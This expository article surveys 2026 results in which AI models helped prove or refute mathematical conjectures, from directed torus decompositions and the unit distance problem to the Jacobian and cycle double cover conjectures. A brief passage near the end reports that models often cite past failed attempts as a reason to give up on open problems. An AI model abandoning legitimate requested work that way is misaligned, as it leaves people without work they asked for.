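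Reitbauer's rule gives four loops when m is even, which is one too many, and swaps cannot remove the extra loop. This obstacle disappears when m is odd, and Park gets from the simplest rule to a full decomposition in five swaps. For even m, Park uses a different rule that changes the codes in only three fibers, with a separate table for m = 4.

### Any number of dimensions

Knuth's problem generalizes from three coordinates to d. The digraph has m^d vertices, with one arc from each vertex for each coordinate, and the task is to divide the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Park worked towards this in stages, starting with odd m. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* (Park, 2026) solved the five-dimensional case in April, and *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026) solved the seven-dimensional case in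 May. A proof for all dimensions, still for odd m, came the same month. In June, Park gave a much shorter proof in *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (2026) and noted that a general theorem for even m was still open.

The September version closed that gap. In *Hamilton Decompositions of Equal-Side Directed Tori*, Park (2026) proves that a decomposition exists for every m ≥ 3 and every d ≥ 2. The theorem cannot include m = 2 in every dimension, because the cube digraph has only twelve Hamiltonian cycles and no three of them are pairwise arc-disjoint. The equal side lengths also matter, since a 3 × 4 grid with the same kind of one-way arcs has no Hamiltonian cycle.

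The main tool is *coordinate splitting*, which builds the d-dimensional digraph from one dimension. Park starts with a ring of m points and draws d parallel arcs from each point to the next. These arcs obviously decompose into d cycles that each go around the ring once. Each split adds a coordinate by replacing every point with m new points, and turns about half of a bundle of parallel arcs in the new direction. After d − 1 splits, each point has one arc in each direction, which gives the digraph in the theorem.

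At each split, Park has to choose which cycles take the new direction at which points. Suppose a cycle takes the new direction k times while going once around its old route. When it returns to its old starting point, the new coordinate has moved by k. If k and m have no common factor, the new coordinate takes m rounds to return to its original value, and by then the cycle has visited every new vertex. Otherwise, the cycle breaks into several loops.

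The June paper gives a small example with m = 3 and d = 3. One cycle takes the new direction at point 0 of the ring, another at point 1 and the third at point 2, so k = 1 for each. If each vertex is written as its old position followed by its new coordinate, the first cycle runs through 00, 11, 21, 01, 12, 22, 02, 10 and 20 before returning to 00. Each of the three cycles visits all nine vertices.

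The same split is impossible for even m. Each of the three cycles must take the new direction a number of times that has no factor in common with m, so each number must be odd. The sum of the three numbers would then be odd, but it must equal m, because exactly one cycle takes the new direction at each of the m points.

An even number of odd numbers has an even sum, so the conflict disappears when d is even, and Park shows that the splits can then continue to the end. For odd d from 7 up, Park starts with one of the d cycles made of two loops. This makes the number of loops d + 1, which is even, so the splits can proceed. At the end, an exchange of arcs among three cycles joins the two loops into one. A three-way exchange can do this because only swaps between two cycles must preserve the parity of the loop count.

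The hard part is making sure that the final exchange still works after all the splits. Park marks the vertices where the exchange will take place and arranges each split so that the cycles keep visiting the marked vertices in the same order. The exchange involves m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices (39 for m = 4), however large d is. Dimensions 3 and 5 are too small for this method, so Park gives separate constructions for them.

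Park also formalized the full theorem in Lean. The proof uses 106 axioms besides Lean's three standard ones, all from finite calculations that Lean ran as compiled code, so accepting it requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Of the 106, 88 come from Park's first proof for odd m and 18 from the even case. Fourteen of those 18 concern the three-dimensional cases with m = 6 or 8, which Stappers's solutions already covered. The general arguments for even m, which cover all even d and all odd d from 7 up, use only the standard axioms.

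According to Park's disclosures, AI models did a large share of this work. After the first proof for odd m, Park asked GPT-5.5 Pro for a shorter one, and the model produced the splitting idea. It also produced a supporting claim that was too general to be true, and a counterexample led to the corrected version in the June paper. GPT-5.5 Codex helped with the Lean code. For the even case, Park used GPT-6-Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and states that generative AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, calculations, formalization and writing. Park chose the research direction and the proof strategy, reviewed the mathematics, and takes sole responsibility for the results.

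## Constructions and counterexamples: hypergraphs, unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

Between March and July 2026, AI models solved three other problems whose answer is a construction or a counterexample. One, about hypergraphs, was nearly as obscure as Knuth's. The other two, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, were among the best-known open problems in their fields.

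### A hypergraph problem for about ten specialists

The hypergraph problem comes from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved research questions that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test models. A *hypergraph* is a set of vertices with a list of edges, where each edge can contain any number of vertices. The problem is to find a hypergraph with as many vertices as possible such that, for any choice of edges, at most a given number n of vertices lie in exactly one of the chosen edges. Every vertex must lie in at least one edge of the hypergraph, since otherwise one could add vertices that belong to no edge without limit.

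For n = 2, the edges {1, 2} and {1, 3} work. Choosing either edge alone gives a count of 2. Choosing both also gives 2, because vertex 1 then lies in two chosen edges and is not counted. A limit of 2 therefore allows at least three vertices.

Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and Paul Larson came to this question through work on the convergence of infinite series. They had a construction with k_n vertices, where k₁ = 1. For larger n, n is split into two whole numbers that are as equal as possible, and k_n is the sum of their k values plus n/2, rounded down. This gives k₂ = 3, k₄ = 8 and k₂₀ = 60. In a 2019 paper they conjectured that a better construction exists, but they could not find one then or in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

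Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* sets this as a programming task: write a program that takes any n and prints a hypergraph with at least c × k_n vertices, for some fixed c above 1. The improvement must appear by n = 15, and the program must finish within ten minutes for n up to 100. Epoch also set two single cases with n = 20 and at most 20 edges. One requires 64 vertices, which people already knew how to reach, and the other requires 66, which nobody had reached. With 20 edges, a computer can check an answer by trying every subset of the edges, about a million.

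In March, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution to the full problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. Brian had wondered whether the approach might work but thought it would be hard to carry out. The new construction removes an inefficiency in the old one, and Brian was pleased with how well its lower bound matches the known upper bound. A Lean project, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, covers the result with c = 26/25, an improvement of 4 percent.

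Brian had estimated that about ten people knew the problem well, that five to ten had seriously tried it, and that an expert would need one to three months. So people had probably put more effort into it than into Knuth's problem, though still very little. Epoch later gave several other models four tries each. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that solved Knuth's odd case, succeeded once. The older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Four tries per model is a small sample, but the results suggest that models became able to solve the problem within a single generation.

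This result is the most like the solution to Knuth's problem, because both problems require one rule that covers infinitely many sizes. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote up its argument, but Epoch AI did not check whether the other models could prove that their programs always work.

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

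In 1946 Paul Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. On a large grid, most points have 12 others at distance 5. Four are five squares away along a row or column, and eight are three squares away in one direction and four in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into 1, which gives about 6n pairs. On larger grids, one can choose a distance at which most points have even more partners. Erdős obtained n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs this way, for some constant C. The extra exponent C/log log n tends to 0 as n grows.

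Erdős conjectured that no construction could do essentially better. The exact conjecture is an upper bound of the same form, n^(1 + C/log log n), perhaps with a larger C. A looser version only requires the exponent to approach 1 as n grows. The best proven upper bound is much weaker, a constant times n^(4/3), and its exponent has not improved since 1984.

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had refuted the conjecture. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1. This exceeds Erdős's bound for every C once n is large enough, and it also refutes the looser form of the conjecture.

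OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The AI-written prompt defined the problem, asked for a proof or disproof of the exact bound, and ruled out partial progress. An AI grading pipeline rated the model's answer as very likely correct before anyone at OpenAI studied it. OpenAI reprinted the full original answer, which is about three pages long.

### More unit steps from the same primes

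The proof starts by treating each point in Erdős's grid as a *Gaussian integer*, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes factor further in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. Adding this number to a point therefore moves it a distance of 1.

With t such primes, choosing which of each prime's two factors goes in the numerator gives 2^t unit steps. These steps are fractions whose denominator is the product of the primes, so a point set that uses them all needs a grid at least that fine, which takes many more points. The product of the first t suitable primes grows faster than any fixed power of 2^t, so the number of steps per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, as it does in Erdős's grid.

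OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A *number field* extends the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomials, and its *degree* measures how large the extension is. The Gaussian case has degree 2. The model used fields formed by adding i to a real field of degree f. In a suitable field, each of the t primes splits into f pairs of factors, so there are up to 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair, while the denominator does not grow with f.

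A number in such a field has f different complex values, which serve as its coordinates in a space with f complex dimensions. The construction shifts the set of numbers with the fixed denominator by a suitable amount, then takes those whose coordinates all lie in discs of a fixed radius. It keeps only the first coordinate of each, which gives distinct points in the plane. A unit step has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, so it still has length 1 in the plane.

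The discs contain at most e^(Bf) points, where B does not depend on f. If each point has about e^(cf) partners on average, with c also fixed, then this average is at least n^(c/B), a fixed power of n. The argument could fail because some steps lead outside the discs and because many choices of factors do not correspond to an actual number in the field. Larger discs can mostly prevent the first problem, but the second is more serious.

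To deal with this, the proof sorts the choices into classes and compares choices within the same class, since any two choices in a class give an actual unit step. This yields at least 2^(tf)/h steps, where h is the field's *class number*. The proof therefore needs fields of ever larger degree in which the chosen primes split completely and h grows more slowly than 2^(tf). Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build such fields. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that certain towers of number fields are infinite, and later work by Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire made it possible to control how primes split in them.

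### Checking and improving the disproof

OpenAI sent a draft to outside mathematicians. Nine of them published a shorter proof and their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory, quickly concluded that the argument was correct. Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if one uses higher powers of its factors. One version in the companion paper uses the prime 101 and a tower built from 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. It gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

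Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Others raised it further on online forums, often with help from ChatGPT. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page that tracks the records, lists 1.0358 as the best value posted by about May 25. Sawin also showed that this method cannot raise the exponent past about 1.243, so it cannot close the gap to 4/3 by itself.

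Two Lean formalizations followed. The one in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines, and the other, by a system called Aleph Prover, has about 33,000. Both assume the same two results from the older literature on towers of fields. The shorter version's statements of those results were compared by hand with the original papers.

### Why nobody had found it

The unit distance problem was one of the best-known open problems in combinatorics. Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on it. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. On April 16, Bloom had listed it among the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that AI had so far solved only much easier ones.

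Most of that effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought about it a little and never considered that it might be false. But when Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, he found that most of it was attempts to build a counterexample.

Sawin explained why looking for a counterexample was not enough to find one. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number field and use more and more primes. This gives Erdős's old bound again whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that fields of higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample using different fields of bounded degree. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but the number of choices involved was daunting.

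Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that AI had disproved it, because he expected a proof to need a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things. To make this more precise, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to rediscover it. The hints for this proof might be to look for a counterexample, replace the Gaussian integers with other number fields, and let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers thought the whole list would be fairly short.

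Melanie Matchett Wood made a similar point about people. She believed the same group of experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Both comments judge the proof's difficulty in hindsight, and Tsimerman warned that a finished proof always makes an idea look more obvious than it was. The disproof is still a much larger achievement than Claude's answer to Knuth, because so many people had tried the problem and the solution needed tools from a distant field.

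### Claude Mythos, Gemini and the sum-product conjecture

Anthropic employees soon said that their Claude Mythos model could solve the problem too. The engineer Sholto Douglas called its argument a "cute, simple proof", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. Anthropic ran several copies of the model independently, had one copy summarize their ideas, and gave the summary to more copies that also worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model.

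The short version of the Mythos construction proves less than OpenAI's theorem, but it needs only simpler number theory. It beats n^(1 + C/log log n) for every constant C, which refutes Erdős's exact bound, but it does not gain a fixed power of n. Its Lean proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three. Putting the towers of fields back into the construction recovers OpenAI's full result, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*.

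Lin and colleagues also ran their Google system, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's proof. They started the run after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew the conjecture was false.

A week after the announcement, people used number fields of growing degree to refute another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture. According to the conjecture, every large set of N numbers has close to N² different sums of two members or close to N² different products of two members. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 have only 199 different sums but thousands of different products, while the first 100 powers of 2 have only 199 different products but 5,050 different sums. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs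 arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most N^(2 − c), with a fixed c above 0. The paper sketches an explicit calculation that gives c = 0.00000087.

An older example multiplies every number in an interval by every power of 2 up to some limit. Many products coincide, but the powers of 2 spread out so quickly that this helps very little. Bloom and colleagues replaced the powers of 2 with *units*, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. A suitable field of high degree contains a huge number of units of moderate size. Multiplying by them produces many repeated products without spreading the set out too far, so the number of sums also stays small.

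OpenAI's result prompted these four mathematicians to return to the idea, but they did nearly all the work themselves. Early on, they discussed their ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one short lemma. The sum-product conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) showed that constructions of this type cannot refute the conjecture within a single fixed field.

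### One map against the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its *Jacobian determinant*, computed from the nine partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible, meaning that no two nearby points have the same image.

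The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole map has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. The coordinates can be complex numbers, and the question can be asked in any dimension n. A single map with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture.

Levent Alpöge announced such a map on July 19, in a casual post on X on the day of the World Cup final. The Anthropic mathematician had found it using Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. His announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Writing u for 1 + xy, the three new coordinates are:

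- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A hand calculation shows that two points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the map sends this point to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2. The first coordinate of the image is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also has this image.

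The other check is that the determinant is constant. Near the origin the map is approximately (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is −2, so if the determinant is constant, it must equal −2 everywhere. Since the map has degree 7, the determinant could have degree as high as 18, with well over a thousand coefficients. Multiplying it out is tedious by hand but quick with a computer algebra program, and every term except the constant −2 cancels.

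These two calculations complete the proof. Knuth's problem, by contrast, asked about every m above 2, so no finite list of decompositions could settle it. A single m without a decomposition would have refuted the claim that one always exists, just as Alpöge's map refutes the Jacobian conjecture.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that computer-checked proofs in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement, and adds one in Isabelle, another proof checker. Checking the counterexample was easier than finding it. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, far fewer than the number of conditions on the determinant, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

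Two days later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao explained why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them can supply the linear factor. Three different pairs of factors therefore have the same product, which is why three points can share an image.

Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one leaves their product unchanged, so the construction needs a rule that fixes the scale. Tao's version sets the *resultant* of the two factors equal to 1. The resultant is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so the root of the linear factor must differ from both roots of the quadratic. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. This makes the map reversible near every point.

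A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients. The condition on the resultant leaves four degrees of freedom, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic leaves three. Surprisingly, for the right choice of coefficient, a polynomial change of coordinates turns the resulting curved space into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

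The same map can be extended to four or more coordinates by applying it to the first three and leaving the others unchanged. The determinant is still −2, and different points still have the same image, so the conjecture is false in every dimension from three up. It is true in one dimension, where a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is linear, and it remains open in two.

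## Short proofs built from known methods: Erdős problems, cycle double covers and a physics identity

Alpöge's map refuted a conjecture, but AI models also proved several general statements between January and July 2026. Each proof was a few pages long and used methods that specialists already knew.

### Erdős problem 728: counting carries

Problem 728 is about factorials. Suppose a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. How large can the gap a + b − n be? For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, with a gap of 2.

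Without further conditions, choosing very large a and b makes the gap arbitrarily large. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved a version in which a and b must stay below a fixed fraction of n. The gap can still be about any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. The condition then requires the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" to divide "2m choose m". To show this, the proof compares how often each prime p divides the two numbers. Ernst Kummer's classical theorem gives the count for the second number as the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding it to itself produces two carries, so "10 choose 5", which is 252, is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

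Any digit of at least p/2 produces a carry, and a typical m has many such digits. The first coefficient can cause trouble only if a high power of p divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k, which is rare. When M is large, the bad values of m for all the relevant primes together are too few to fill the range from M to 2M, so some m in that range works.

Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar arguments on related questions, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The forum user KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for problem 728. But when forum users asked Pomerance, he replied on January 11 that a modification of his 2015 argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote it up. AI also solved problems 729 and 401 that week, and both followed from variations on the same proof.

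### Erdős problem 1196: a random walk through the divisors

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding 1/(a log a) over all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. Jared Lichtman proved a few years ago that the primes have the largest possible sum, about 1.637.

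Problem 1196 concerns the sum when every member is large. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the sum can then exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. The bound can't be lower than 1, because the sum for the numbers with exactly k prime factors approaches 1 as k grows. The best proven bound, also by Lichtman, was about 1.399.

In April an amateur gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture without further help. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* as a random walk through divisors. At each step, the walk divides the current number n by a random prime power, choosing each p^k that divides n with probability log p/log n. From 12, for example, it goes to 6 or to 3 with probability 28 percent each, and to 4 with probability 44 percent. The probabilities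 add up to 1 because the logarithm of n is the sum of the logarithms of its prime factors, counted with repetition.

Every number on such a walk divides the numbers before it, so the walk can meet at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of meeting each member therefore add up to at most 1. One version of the proof reverses the walk, starting at 1 and multiplying at each step. This walk meets any large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n). Adding these probabilities over a primitive set of large numbers gives almost exactly Erdős's sum, which is therefore at most slightly above 1.

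Specialists had worked on primitive sets for 90 years without using this walk. Alexeev and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work, starting with Erdős's 1935 paper, implicitly used a different walk that always removes the largest prime factor. That walk involves no chance, and on its own it gives a bound of only about 1.78.

In the paper, Lichtman, Tao and six coauthors reworked the model's proof and used its method on other questions. This gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes and a proof of a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, a more general statement about primitive sets. For the theorem about the primes, people designed the walk and suggested the key estimates, and the model helped with the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved, by itself, problem 1217, about how many members of a dense set can lie on one infinite chain in which each number divides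 the next. The solution of 1196 is more important than that of 728 because its method turned out to be useful across a whole research area.

### Covering every edge twice

The cycle double cover conjecture was much better known than either of these problems. It is about *graphs*, in which the edges, or lines between vertices, have no direction. A *cycle* is a closed route that repeats no vertex and may skip some. A *cycle double cover* is a list of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice.

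A graph with four vertices A, B, C and D and an edge between every two of them has six edges. The cycles ABCDA, ABDCA and ACBDA use four edges each, and every edge belongs to exactly two of the three, so they form a cycle double cover. These cycles are Hamiltonian, but the cycles in a double cover don't have to be, and the four triangles in the graph also form one.

Some graphs cannot have a cycle double cover because they contain a *bridge*, an edge whose removal cuts off part of the graph, like the only road between two towns. A cycle that crossed a bridge would have no way back, so no cycle contains one. The conjecture is that every graph without bridges has a cycle double cover.

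One reason to believe it comes from drawing graphs on surfaces. If a cycle borders every region of a drawing, then each edge lies on the border of two regions, and the borders form a cycle double cover. No one knows yet whether every suitably connected graph has such a drawing on some surface.

Knuth's problem also involves dividing a network's connections among cycles, but it concerns only one digraph for each m, and these digraphs all follow the same pattern. A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture has to work for every bridgeless graph, however irregular, so it can't rely on coordinates or a repeating rule.

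*Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter from the graph theorist William Tutte as evidence that the conjecture is at least 80 years old. Most news reports called it 50 years old.

### How the proof works

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture in July. A follow-up paper, *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026), dates both OpenAI's paper and a Lean formalization to July 9. Mathematicians soon simplified the argument. Geelen's *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) presents it in three short sections, and Oum's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) is written for advanced undergraduates.

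Graph theorists already knew that it is enough to consider graphs with exactly three edges at each vertex, and that labels can replace the cycles. Suppose each edge carries two different labels, and each label occurs an even number of times at every vertex. The edges with a given label then split into cycles, because a route along them that enters a vertex can always leave it. Each edge has two labels, so it lies in two cycles.

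The proof uses eight labels, the strings of three bits from 000 to 111. Strings add bit by bit without carrying, so 011 + 001 = 010, and any string added to itself gives 000. In the 1970s François Jaeger proved that one can assign a string other than 000 to each edge of any bridgeless graph so that the strings at every vertex add up to 000. The task is then to turn each edge's string into a pair of labels.

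At a vertex whose three edges have strings x, y and z, a natural way to do this is to give the edge with string x the labels y and z, the edge with y the labels x and z, and the edge with z the labels x and y. Each label then occurs exactly twice at that vertex.

This works in the four-vertex example. If we assign 001 to AB and CD, 010 to AC and BD, and 011 to AD and BC, then the edge AB gets the labels 010 and 011 whether we work from A or from B. The label 001 is on AC, CB, BD and DA, which form one of the three cycles above, and the labels 010 and 011 give the other two.

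In most graphs, the two ends of an edge can assign it different pairs. OpenAI's model fixed this by choosing an extra string for each vertex and adding it to all the labels there. Each label at the vertex still occurs an even number of times. The extra strings must make the two pairs match on every edge, which gives a system of linear equations whose unknowns are bits.

Such a system has a solution unless some of its equations add up to the contradiction 0 = 1. Geelen's proof shows that whenever the left sides of some equations add up to 0, the right sides do too. It adds up the right sides one vertex at a time. Each vertex contributes 1 if an odd number of its edges supply equations to the sum, and 0 otherwise. Counting these edges at every vertex counts each one twice, once at each end, so the total is even and the right sides add up to 0. Suitable strings therefore exist for every graph.

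### The bound of eight

Because there are eight labels, the proof establishes slightly more than the conjecture requires. It gives at most eight groups of edges, each consisting of one or more cycles that share no edges, and every edge is in exactly two groups. Graph theorists call this an "8-cycle double cover".

Some graphs need more than eight single cycles for a double cover, although some news coverage suggested that eight are always enough. In a graph with ten vertices and an edge between every two of them, each vertex has nine edges. The cycles must use each edge twice, which makes 18 uses at each vertex, and a single cycle accounts for at most two of these. A double cover of this graph therefore needs at least nine cycles.

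Four groups are not enough for every graph, and a conjecture that five always are remains open. The proof also settled some other conjectures that were already known to follow from the cycle double cover conjecture. One is Adrian Bondy's conjecture that certain graphs with n vertices and three edges at each vertex need at most n/2 single cycles.

### OpenAI's prompt

OpenAI also published the prompt it had given the model, *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*. It begins with exact definitions, including what counts as a cycle when two edges join the same vertices, and then asks the model to resolve the conjecture completely.

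Much of the rest of the prompt is about effort. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported that it instructed the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents running in parallel. It also instructed the model not to dismiss the problem as unlikely to be solved because it was still unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it "before even thinking of returning or giving up". The model needed just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

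Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the work. The prompt may also have given some mathematical guidance. mNovak, a commenter on Hacker News, wrote that much of it suggested strategies, and quoted a warning against calling an unproved "global compatibility statement" routine. Making the labels agree across the whole graph is a problem of this kind. Whoever wrote the warning probably had some idea where an attempt was likely to fail, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do given only the conjecture.

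The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations. The criticism matters because much of the argument relies on earlier work, especially Jaeger's theorem.

### A relation in the physics of jamming

When spheres pack densely enough, they lock into a rigid mass, which physicists call *jamming*. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi (who later won a Nobel Prize in physics), Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues worked out a theory of jamming for spheres in infinitely many dimensions. Three numbers called a, b and c describe how the solution behaves near the jamming transition. Their calculations gave a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787, and a + b equalled 1 to as many digits as they computed, but they could not prove that the sum is exactly 1.

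The three numbers determine how often nearly touching spheres have very small gaps between them, and how often touching spheres press on each other with very weak forces. Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had linked these two quantities by a different argument, which assumes that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable. The 2014 theory gives the same link if a + b = 1.

Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, describe a 40-prompt conversation with Claude. They first had the model study the equations numerically and write a program to test the relation to high precision, and asked for a proof only at the end. They write that Claude Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself". They found inconsistencies in an early version, which the model corrected, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to refine some minor steps. They also cut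 parts of the draft they found obscure and unnecessary, and published the full conversation.

The proof involves two functions from the 2014 theory. One of them, p, comes from a probability and is always positive. The other, f, goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. Claude multiplied the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrated. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

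where D, N and K are three integrals involving p and f. The 2014 theory already contained the condition D = 2N, so the left side is zero. K is positive as long as f stays between 0 and 1, so 1 − a − b must be zero.

Showing that f stays in this range took more work. The proof treats f as a limiting case of a function of two variables that obeys a type of equation known from population biology. Values that start between 0 and 1 stay in that range under such an equation. The proof assumes some things, such as the existence of the full solution, which physicists have checked numerically but not proved.

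Parisi and Zamponi were unusually well placed to use a model because they knew which relation they wanted to prove, had the equations ready, and could judge the answer themselves.

### Did a reputation for difficulty keep people away?

Sutherland's explanation for short proofs of famous conjectures is that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so it stays unsolved and looks even harder. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

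This only partly explains the cycle double cover conjecture. Noga Alon told Howlett that the conjecture had received considerable attention over the years, and Zhang has written two books on the subject. Many people proved special cases. The conjecture's reputation may have discouraged people from trying simple approaches to the general case, but nobody has recorded how many tried to build a double cover from Jaeger's strings and gave up.

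The explanation fits the Erdős problems even less well. Problem 728 had little reputation, and even its exact meaning was unclear until January. An expert had been improving the bound in Problem 1196 for years, and the obstacle seems to have been a method that everyone took from Erdős.

Parisi and Zamponi had suspected a deep, hidden connection between their two functions, and they say they never tried the approach that worked. Their account supports a modified version of Sutherland's idea, in which people who work hard on a problem can still skip the simple methods because they believe the answer must be deep.

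Models can pick up the same belief from what people have written. Howlett notes that models often cite people's failed attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof, which is why OpenAI's prompt told the model not to do this. There is also a selection effect, because AI companies try their models on many open problems, and those with short proofs are the most likely to be solved, whatever kept people from solving them.

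### Counterexamples and known techniques

In the essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author sorted AI's mathematical results into two categories. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others applied known techniques that experts on the problem did not know or had not thought to use.

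The categories overlap, since the essay puts the unit distance result in the second even though it is also a counterexample. The second category is also so broad that it includes most proofs people publish, along with all four in this section. Jaeger's theorem was standard knowledge among people who worked on cycle double covers, and integration by parts is a basic tool for any physicist.

The essay also claimed, more specifically, that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. No result up to July contradicts this. Problem 1196 comes closest, because its random walk gave specialists a method for many other questions, but the walk takes a few lines to define. Schneier and his co-author expected the limit to disappear "sooner rather than later". Their essay already mentioned an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the finished proof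 came only in November. That proof and the autumn's results on fluid flow are much harder tests of the claim about new frameworks.

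## Zeros of the zeta function, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Between August and November 2026, AI models produced three major results about the Riemann zeta function and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The last was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Zeros and primes

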